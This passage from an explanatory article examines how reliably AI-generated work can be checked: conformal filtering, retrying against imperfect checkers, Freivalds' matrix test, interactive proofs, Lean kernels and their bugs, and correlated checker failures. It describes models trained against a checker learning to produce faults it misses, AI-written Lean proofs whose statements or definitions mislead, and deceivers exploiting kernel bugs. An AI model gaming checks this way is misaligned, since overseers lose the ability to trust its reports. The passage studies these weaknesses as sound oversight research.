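| Hittesdorf and colleagues, older score | Competition mathematics | 97% of answers free of false claims | 0.73 of 7.3 claims |
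| Hittesdorf and colleagues, learned score | Competition mathematics | 97% of answers free of false claims | 1.76 of 7.3 claims |
| Jung and colleagues | Pairs of summaries | 90% agreement with people | 55.7% of verdicts |
| Jung and colleagues | Pairs of chatbot answers | 85% agreement with people | 63.2% of verdicts |

Much of the difference comes from how good the work was before filtering. In the mathematics problems that Hittesdorf and colleagues used, 81% of the solutions contained no error, so a target of 80% would require no deletions. Long answers are much less likely to be free of errors. If an answer makes 25 claims and each is independently true with a probability of 90%, the chance that it contains no false claims is only 7%. The method must then make many deletions even though most individual claims are true.

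How many correct claims are deleted also depends on how well the score separates true claims from false ones. The older score in the table counts how often a model repeats a claim when it answers again, which penalises correct but unusual reasoning. One solution used Vieta's formulas, a valid technique that the model rarely chose. All 12 of its claims were correct, but filtering with the older score at a 94% target deleted them all. Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a score that combines repetition with other features, such as a claim's place in the graph of dependencies, and it kept nine of the 12. At the 97% target in the table, the share of error-free answers was within half a point of the target. At 98% and above, filtering with the trained score also deleted everything, because too few calibration problems contained errors to set so strict a threshold.

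Withholding more work does not help if the checker is confidently wrong, because removing uncertain examples leaves the confident mistakes in place (Lu 2026, *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*). In the running example, the checker accepts 8,750 outputs, 200 of them faulty. Suppose its confidence is low for 50 of those faults but as high for the other 150 as for correct work. Withholding the 1,750 least confident acceptances, including those 50 faults, leaves 150 faults among 7,000 outputs. The residual error rate falls only from 2.3% to about 2.1% and stays there however much more the team withholds. Calibration would at least expose the problem, since no threshold could meet a target of 1% and the procedure would withhold everything.

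### Why the guarantee is only an average

A single threshold for all questions can meet its target overall while failing badly on one kind of question. Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one threshold across eight subjects, with a target of 80%. Among filtered answers from the model Gemma 3, 88% of those about films were free of false claims, but only 65% of those about artworks were. (GPT-4o supplied the labels, so "false" means that GPT-4o marked the claim as incorrect.)

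A team that knows the subject of each question can calibrate a separate threshold for each subject if it has enough labelled examples of each. Rubashevskii and colleagues propose an adaptive method that can be used when the subject is unknown. A small neural network predicts from the question's wording how strict the threshold should be. The method divides each doubt score by that prediction, then uses separate data to calibrate one threshold on the rescaled scores.

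| Filtered answers from Gemma 3, target 80% | One threshold | Adaptive | Separate threshold per subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Average distance from target, all eight subjects | 6.45 points | 0.85 points | 0.50 points |

The adaptive method deleted about as many true claims overall as the single threshold, but more about artworks and fewer about films. Its results also varied more between random splits of the data. The theorem behind it still guarantees only the average, so if the network predicts badly, the average holds but the differences between subjects return.

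Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, cite earlier proofs that an exact guarantee for each input is impossible from finite data without further assumptions. Most inputs are unique, so a calibration set usually contains no other example of the same question, and results on other questions are informative only if similar questions behave alike. A rule whose guarantee had to hold for every question without that assumption would have to withhold nearly all outputs.

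Ye and colleagues aim for a guarantee between one that holds on average and one that holds for each input. The user chooses features of a question, such as how poorly a checker rates the model's first five drafts, and the threshold varies with those features. The guarantee holds on average over all questions and under any reweighting of them that the features can express. If the features are group labels, it holds within each group.

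The guarantee requires only that a set of candidate answers contain at least one correct answer. A set with one correct answer and two wrong ones counts as a success, and someone still has to choose among them. In a test on school mathematics problems with a target of 95%, the questions were sorted into five groups by difficulty. In the worst group, 79.9% of sets contained a correct answer with a single threshold and 88.5% with the adaptive one. The adaptive threshold also reduced the average set from 4.73 answers to 2.35. However, keeping only the top-ranked answer gave 86.5% in the worst group, so most of the gain there did not require an adaptive threshold. The worst group remained below 95% because the chosen features were smooth measures of difficulty, and the theorem does not cover each of the five groups separately.

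A variant of the method adds a guarantee that, like the one from Jung and colleagues, holds for a chosen share of calibration sets. To do this, it lowers the permitted error rate by a margin that shrinks with the square root of the calibration set's size. This guarantee also averages over questions, so it does not limit the error rate within a particular group.

### Retrying until an output passes

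Instead of withholding a rejected output, a system can ask the model for another one. Let a be the chance that a draft is right, and let m and f again be the checker's miss rate and false alarm rate. Each attempt ends with a correct acceptance with probability a(1−f), with a wrong acceptance with probability (1−a)m, and otherwise with a rejection. After a rejection the process starts again with the same odds, so however long it runs, correct and wrong acceptances stay in the same proportion. The chance that the answer finally accepted is right is therefore

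a(1−f) / (a(1−f) + (1−a)m).

With the checker in the running example, on tasks where a draft is right 90% of the time, 97.7% of accepted drafts are right (0.855 / (0.855 + 0.020)). On tasks where a draft is right 10% of the time, the figure is 34.5% (0.095 / (0.095 + 0.180)). The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so a larger computing budget cannot raise either figure. If the checker never accepted a faulty draft, both figures would be 100%.

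Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, and retrying shifts the mix. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 tasks are the easier kind and 1,000 are the harder kind, and the model tries again whenever the checker rejects its draft.

| Round | Tasks still open | Accepted in this round | Faulty among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 8,150 | 360 (4%) |
| 2 | 1,850 | 1,184 | 153 (13%) |
| 3 | 666 | 268 | 97 (36%) |
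| 4 | 399 | 120 | 69 (57%) |

Most easy tasks pass in the first round, so hard tasks make up a growing share of those left. If the model continues until every task has an accepted answer, the residual error rate rises from 4.4% after one round to 8.6%. A team that tracked only the number of finished tasks would see steady progress and miss the rise in errors.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this ceiling for checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers. It shows that if a strong model's single attempts are right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, no number of retries lets the weak model match it. With the checker in the running example, a model that is right 10% of the time can reach at most 34.5% accuracy by retrying, so a model that is right 40% of the time is more accurate with a single unchecked attempt.

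Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two collections of short programming tasks that come with a basic set of tests and a much more thorough one. They used the basic tests as the checker and the thorough ones to determine which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the basic tests, weaker models had a larger share of wrong ones, and several models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. They suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile solutions. The formula predicts much the same pattern without that explanation, because a weaker model submits more wrong drafts to the same checker.

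They also considered the harm of accepting a wrong program. In the table above, if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the team should stop after the third round, because more than half of the answers accepted in the fourth are wrong. In their experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free. For some weak models, the best number was zero when a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good.

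The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the checker errs equally often on every draft, but neither assumption holds exactly. A model that repeats the same wrong answer to a checker with fixed tests gets the same verdict every time, so retrying adds no risk and no benefit. Retrying is dangerous when the model cannot solve the task but keeps giving different answers. At a miss rate of 20%, the checker has an 89% chance of accepting at least one of ten independent wrong drafts.

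Newer methods use a checker while an answer is being written as well as at the end. A common design, *beam search*, scores several partial solutions after each step and continues only with the highest-scoring ones. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be too high, so a wider search favours steps that the checker overrates. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2026 in which such a search became less accurate as it grew wider. The paper's own method gives the checker less control. It accepts a proposed step with a probability that depends on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether the solution is likely to succeed from there. It repeats this to produce several complete solutions and takes the most common answer. The paper reports higher average accuracy than the alternatives it tested, on five sets of reasoning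 problems, but gives no bound on the remaining errors.

### Selecting or training against a checker

A detection rate measured on ordinary drafts does not apply to outputs chosen because they passed, since the checker has missed any faults left in them. A conformal threshold loses its guarantee for the same reason. A threshold calibrated on first drafts might detect 90% of faulty first drafts, but if the model retries until an output scores below the threshold, the threshold detects none of the faults in the final outputs. Keeping the guarantee would require calibrating on outputs of the whole retry procedure.

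Lu gives an example in which each candidate looks safe on its own, but selecting one because it passed is unsafe. An auditor picks one of eight tests at random and keeps it secret, and each of eight candidate programs passes a different one of the tests. Any candidate chosen in advance has a one-in-eight chance of passing. If a team submits the candidates one after another against the same secret test, one is certain to pass by the eighth attempt, although it would fail the other seven tests. Even if the auditor picks a new test at random for each candidate, the chance that at least one passes is still 66%.

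As a remedy, Lu proposes testing each new version against the current one on fresh tasks and dividing the permitted risk of a wrong decision among all proposals, including rejected ones. If a team plans 20 proposals and allows a total risk of 5%, each comparison is allowed a risk of 0.25%. Lu's rule then requires about 1,200 fresh tasks per proposal to accept an average gain of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores must also reflect the quality that matters in use. If a biased judge always prefers the worse version, more comparisons make the wrong decision look better supported.

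Training has a similar effect on the running example, where the checker catches 800 of 1,000 faults. Suppose a developer trains the model to produce outputs that the checker accepts, and this removes three-quarters of the faults that the checker can catch but none of the others. The new model makes 400 faults in 10,000 outputs, and the checker still misses 200 of them. Its detection rate has fallen from 80% to 50%, although the checker has not changed. A team that relied on the old rate would expect a residual error rate of 0.9%, but the true rate is 2.1%.

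The outcome is worse if the model learns to produce faults that the checker misses, a risk that Stroebl and colleagues also raise. If missed faults double to 400 and caught faults fall to 200, the residual error rate rises to 4.3%. But the acceptance rate also rises, from 87.5% to 93.3%, so the work appears to have improved. To find the new error rate, the team has to label a fresh random sample of the outputs accepted after training.

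## Checks whose chance of error is proved

When a developer trains a model against an AI checker, the checker's detection rate can fall, because the model may learn which faults get through. Some checks avoid this weakness by using randomly chosen questions, with a proved limit on the chance of missing a fault, whatever produced it.

### A random test of a matrix product

A *matrix* is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, takes n³ multiplications by the usual method, or a billion when n is 1,000. Suppose an AI system gives a matrix C as the product AB. A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 checks C without computing AB. The checker picks a random column v of n zeros and ones, computes Bv, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with Cv. If the two differ, C is wrong. The test multiplies a matrix by a column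 three times, which takes n² multiplications each time, or three million in total when n is 1,000.

A wrong C can pass by luck. The *two-element field* is the simplest arithmetic in which to see this. Its only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let B have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their product has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), but the AI system returns a C with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the last entry is wrong. The checker can draw four different columns:

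| v | Bv | A(Bv) | Cv | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Fail |

The wrong product passes half the time, and no wrong product of any size passes more often. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give a short proof in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry in some row r and column s. The test passes only if every entry of Dv is zero. If all the other entries of v are fixed, switching entry s between 0 and 1 changes the r-th entry of Dv, so at most one of the two values makes it zero. Both values are equally likely, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. It passes k independent tests with probability at most 2^−k.

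This probability comes entirely from the draw of v, so it holds for every wrong C, including one designed to deceive the checker. The producer must commit to C before the checker draws v, because a producer who knew that v would be (1, 0) could submit the wrong C in the example undetected.

If 1,000 of 10,000 matrix products are wrong, running one test on each product accepts at most 500 of the wrong ones on average, and running ten tests accepts at most about one. With twenty tests, the average falls to at most about one wrong product per thousand such batches. Correct products always pass, so after ten tests only about 0.01% of the accepted products are wrong. This percentage depends on how many products were wrong to begin with. If only 10 of the 10,000 were correct, ten tests could accept about ten wrong products, and half of the accepted products would be wrong. Retrying also raises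 the risk, since each new wrong attempt has its own chance of passing. A thousand attempts multiply the risk by at most a thousand, and ten more tests per attempt offset that increase.

### Questioning a prover

An *interactive proof* extends the idea to a conversation. A *prover* with unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a *verifier* with very little asks questions based on secret random choices. Suppose the prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two pens differ in colour. The verifier hides the pens, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but has to guess if the pens are identical, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

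An interactive proof needs two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. *Soundness* here means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability. A fast verifier can use an interactive proof to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (the theorem IP = PSPACE). As far as anyone knows, these problems include many that the verifier could not solve alone.

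Zhang and colleagues adapt this framework to a person who questions an AI system and sometimes makes mistakes. The person starts with an evidence value of 1. Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be a lower limit on the chance that the person does so. A false claim then fails with probability at least c(1−q), so it passes with probability at most

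b = 1 − c(1−q).

Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/b. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the threshold is 20.

Suppose the claim is false and the evidence stands at M. After the next check it is M/b with probability at most b, and otherwise zero, so on average it is at most M. The average therefore never rises above its starting value of 1. This means the evidence can reach 20 in at most 5% of reviews, because a larger share would push the average above 1. The argument holds even if the AI adapts its answers to everything said so far, as long as b is a valid limit at every step.

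With the matrix test, q is 1/2. The table assumes that the AI answers every question properly.

| Chance that the person does a check correctly | Largest chance b that a false claim passes | Passes needed to reach 20 | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.500 | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 0.505 | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 0.550 | 6 | 53% |

A person's mistakes matter more when the claim is true, because a single wrong "fail" ends the review. The alternative is one long check of everything, which a person may also get wrong. In an example with two 20-by-20 matrices, Zhang and colleagues compare five random tests with multiplying the matrices directly. Their upper limit on the chance of accepting a wrong product is 3.3% for the five tests and 6.2% for direct multiplication. But they assumed how tiring each task is rather than measuring it, and halving the assumed load lowers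 the limit for direct multiplication to 3.4%.

### Where the limits could come from

The theorem takes q and c as given, so someone has to justify them for each task. In the matrix test, q follows from algebra. An exact checker, such as a program that checks formal proofs, never passes a false claim, so q is zero. For many practical tasks, the best available method is to draw at random from a complete list of requirements.

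Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that claims a conference schedule of ten sessions has no conflicts. The organiser first writes down all 100 requirements: one for the availability of speakers and room in each session, and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. If the schedule has a conflict, checking a random requirement exposes it with probability at least 1/100. An organiser who never made a mistake would need 299 passed checks to reach 20. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes a clean sample of the same size, because the calculation is the same. An organiser who is right 90% of the time would need 332 passed checks. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be quicker and, if done correctly, would show whether the schedule has a conflict.

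Random spot checks do badly here because one conflict affects only one requirement in a hundred, whereas one wrong matrix entry affects half of all possible tests. Much of the work in designing interactive proofs is rewriting a claim so that a single error shows up almost everywhere. This requires the claim to have a precise mathematical structure, which research papers and legal arguments lack.

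An organiser would probably do better by following up on suspicious entries. But nobody can prove how often follow-up questions expose a conflict, so passing them does not lower the proved chance of error. If only one question in five is a random draw and the rest are follow-ups, an organiser who is right 90% of the time needs 1,663 passed checks.

Labelled examples can instead be used to measure a miss rate, but that rate is an average over past claims, and the check may miss more errors when an AI adapts its answers. Repeating an unreliable check helps only under strict conditions. Lu proves that if each run is right with probability at least two-thirds on the output in question, the majority verdict of N independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), so 55 runs are enough to bring the chance of error below 5%. Repeated verdicts from an AI judge are not independent, because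 the judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

### AI checkers that question AI provers

The same three researchers had already tried the conversation with an AI on both sides, in *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). One model gives an answer and three to five smaller claims that support it. A second model accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim. The system reports an answer only if the second model accepts it and the first never changed it. The paper measures accuracy, but states that the guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over, because a model may miss a flaw or reject a sound argument and there is no known limit on how often either happens.

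On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, 84% to 98% of reported answers were right, depending on the models. With GPT-5.4 as the prover and a smaller version of it as the checker, 97.6% of reported answers were right, but the system reported only 43% of its answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, it reported 77% of its answers. Of these, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the withheld ones. Asking Sonnet each question eight times and keeping only unanimous answers gave 91.5% accuracy on 72% of the questions, but took more than twice as many model calls, so it is unclear whether questioning was the best way to use Sonnet.

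On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, the answers that Haiku accepted from the same pair's runs were less often right than the others, at 15.2% against about 22%. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it could partly assess and accepted those it could not assess at all. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on this test, with 59% of reported answers right and 31% of withheld ones. A proved limit on the chance of error would have held for both pairs.

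### Computing how often a model breaks a rule

For short responses, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on a model's behaviour without drawing a sample. It does this for rules that a program can check, such as "the response contains no address from this list". A language model writes in *tokens*, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the chance that the model produces exactly that response.

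BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved response. If the response is incomplete, BEAVER gets the probabilities of all possible next tokens from the model. If it is complete, the rule-checking program classifies it. Suppose the responses found to keep the rule have a total probability of 60%, those found to break it have 25%, and the unexplored remainder has 15%. The chance that the model keeps the rule is then between 60% and 75%. Unlike a confidence bound, these limits cannot be wrong because of an unlucky sample, and they can only get tighter as the search continues.

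Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to test five models on leaks of private email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, with 300 prompts for each task. They called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule. For toxic text, with the same computing budget, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that drew random responses and added up their probabilities. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. For insecure code, though, it left 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model.

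The prompts were a random sample, so generalizing to all prompts of that kind again requires a Clopper–Pearson bound. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts designed to extract email addresses were risky for each of the five models.

The method needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often do not publish. The tests covered only responses of up to 32 tokens, because the number of possible responses grows rapidly with length. Wadhwa and colleagues count code as insecure only if it matches one of a fixed set of patterns. If the patterns miss a type of flaw, code with only that flaw counts as secure, so their limits are correct only under this definition of "insecure".

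### Formal proof in Lean

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular system for formal proofs among mathematicians. In Lean, the *statement* expresses the theorem in a precise programming language. The *proof* is a construction that is supposed to establish the statement. The *kernel* is a fairly small program that checks every step of the proof against fixed rules.

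A sound kernel rejects every invalid proof, whatever its source. An AI system can therefore make any number of attempts, and a proof accepted on the millionth is as reliable as one accepted on the first. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a kernel, because the kernel only has to check the proof it receives. If it rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true.

Formal proofs used to take a lot of human labour to write. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and was 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

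### What the OpenAI manuscripts show about statements

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

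The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who assumed that Lean code meant the kernel had checked the main theorem would be wrong for about 13% of these results, even if the kernel made no mistakes.

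Buzzard proposes four questions for anyone who wants to rely on Lean code written by AI:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean accepts it when someone else runs it?
3. Which *axioms*, or unproved assumptions, does the proof use?
4. Does a second, independent kernel also accept the proof?

Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would not accept a proof of it.

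That mistake is harmless because it makes the theorem impossible to prove. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny presents small files that appear to prove absurdities such as 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the files use misleading definitions and pass every automated check, including one by a second kernel. Only a person who reads the definitions will notice the problem. Two others rely on an extra axiom or an unfinished proof, which a standard Lean command reveals by listing the assumptions.

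Reading the definitions can take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the definitions behind the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. A mistake in a definition would probably have made such a delicate theorem false, and then no proof could have passed Lean's check. This argument is weaker for a simple statement, where a mistake may just as easily make the theorem trivial.

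Compiling can be hard too. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files using the four questions. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. All the mistakes were in the descriptions and the upkeep, which kernels do not check.

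A Lean proof also doesn't show that a written proof of the same theorem is sound. An AI system that translates a paper into Lean may silently repair a broken step or take a different route, because its task is to produce something that compiles. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, and found that the arguments do not correspond. The theorem is proved, since the kernel checked the Lean version, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written version has to check that step separately.

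### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is itself a program and can contain faults. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that for one complicated kind of definition, the kernel discarded part of the definition without checking it, so anyone could prove anything by putting nonsense in that part. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

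The independent kernel nanoda, in a version that was a week out of date, also accepted the disproof. It checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let the nonsense through. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because it had copied that part of the kernel's design.

The episode led to a dispute over whether a second kernel is worth having. A few days later, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days after that, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used AI to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The researcher was looking for bugs, so Paulson's observation may still hold for errors in ordinary use. But the bugs do show that a second kernel makes deception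 harder, because the deceiver then needs a bug in each kernel.

AI is making such bugs easier to find. The release notes of Lean (2026) credit GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to find another kernel bug that July. The surrounding software is also at risk. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean displaying check marks next to a few lines of nonsense. The cause was a fault in a function that cuts up strings of text, and the kernel's logic was sound. But when writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

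### A kernel with its own proof

Breitner's answer was con-leche, a kernel that has been proved reliable. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory, which means that all of it can be read as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can never accept one. This rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz disproof. Con-leche checks Lean's main library of mathematics, 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

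*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes some assumptions that remain. The proof assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. Mathematicians already rely on this, though Lean's version needs a little more than the standard axioms. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier results that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent together with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large sets. The checking is also circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a wrong proof through, but only if the proof happened to use that bug.

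The proof also covers only con-leche's source code, which a faulty compiler could turn into a program that behaves differently. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a version in the programming language Rust, with a proof that it follows the same method. To go unnoticed, a compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way. Lean ships with both kernels, along with nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs them all.

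In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians used con-leche to check it. The hypothesis is now proved. It has an advantage over many of OpenAI's results because mathematicians have known for more than 150 years what its statement should be.

### Proofs about code

Programs can also have formal proofs, in which the theorem states that the program meets a *specification*, a precise description of what it should do. It is easy to leave requirements out of a specification. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. To rule this out, the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even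 then, it allows a program that takes years to finish or one that sends a copy of the list to an outsider.

The proof may also be about a simplified description of the program. Category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how engineers proved a property of the balance checks in a blockchain. They first proved it for a mathematical model of the checks, and only later proved that the actual C++ function was equivalent to the model. Other properties worth proving had not yet been proved.

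AI systems can write specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow that studied three existing programs, wrote specifications for them and proved more than 1,200 theorems, with almost no human labour. It found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. But proving many theorems does not guarantee that they cover what users care about, and an AI system that misunderstands a request may put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the specification.

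Suppose that all 10,000 outputs in the running example are code changes with proofs, and that the kernel makes no mistakes. In 200 of them, the specification leaves out something the user needed, and the code gets that wrong. The residual error rate is then zero measured against the written specifications, but 2% measured against what the users wanted. No kernel can measure the second rate, because the proof does not record what users want. People can still bound it by comparing a random sample of accepted changes with the original requests.

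## Combining several AI checkers

Most AI-generated work has no formal specification for a kernel to check, so teams often add more AI checkers to catch more faults. How much this helps depends on how often the checkers miss the same faults.

### How many faults get past three checkers

Suppose the team runs the 1,000 faulty outputs in the running example through three checkers that each miss 20% of faults, and accepts an output only if all three accept it. If the checkers err independently, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. On average, 8 faults get through, compared with 200 for a single checker.

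Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 faults (5%) are in a *shared blind spot*, a set of faults that all three checkers miss. Each checker still misses 200 faults in total, so it misses 150 of the other 950, or 15.8%. If the checkers err independently on those 950, all three miss about 4 of them (950 × 0.158³). Adding the 50 in the blind spot gives about 54, nearly seven times as many as before, although each checker's miss rate is still 20%.

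If the blind spot covers a share s of faults and each of k checkers independently misses a share a of the rest, the share that gets past all of them is

s + (1−s)aᵏ.

More checkers shrink only the second term. Ten checkers of this kind would still miss the 50 faults in the blind spot.

If nothing is known about how the checkers' misses overlap, the combined miss rate is only guaranteed to be no higher than that of the best single checker. Three checkers that each miss 200 faults might all miss the same 200, or there might be no fault that all three miss.

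Flagging every output that any checker flags also increases false alarms. If each checker flags 5% of correct outputs, independently of the others, a correct output passes all three with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%. The team then holds back 14.3% of correct outputs, or 1,284 of 9,000. With ten checkers, it would hold back 40%.

A majority vote flags an output only if at least two of the three checkers flag it. This cuts false alarms to 0.7% of correct outputs but misses more faults. The table compares the two rules, assuming that the checkers' false alarms are independent.

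| How the misses overlap | Faults accepted if one flag is enough | Residual error rate | Faults accepted by majority vote | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 | 0.1% | 104 | 1.2% |
| Shared blind spot of 5% | 54 | 0.7% | 114 | 1.3% |
| Worst case | 200 | 2.5% | 300 | 3.2% |

A single checker has a residual error rate of 2.3%. In the worst case, three checkers do worse than one under either rule. If one flag is enough to reject an output, all three checkers miss the same 200 faults, and together they accept fewer correct outputs than one checker would. Under a majority vote, a fault gets through when any two checkers miss it, so their 600 misses can let through up to 300 faults.

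### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same question with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the system uses the output that most of the programs give. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before it ran on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and every version was right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126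 expected if failures were independent, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were gaps in reasoning that anyone might have. To test whether three points lie on a line, a program can compute the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. The shared faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

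Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one small program in their experiment and did not claim that N-version programming never works. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers proponents of the method who disputed the study. The experiment's result also matters for checking, because some engineers had proposed testing two versions against each other and assuming the output was correct whenever the two outputs matched. A team that trusts an output because two AI checkers accept it makes the same assumption.

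Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake. When the specification required the smallest circle containing three points, they computed the circle through all three, which can be larger.

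Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that drop came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, which is also the exact number on which the programs in each of the three languages failed together. This suggests that voting removed the individual mistakes but not the shared one.

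### Nine judges, about two votes

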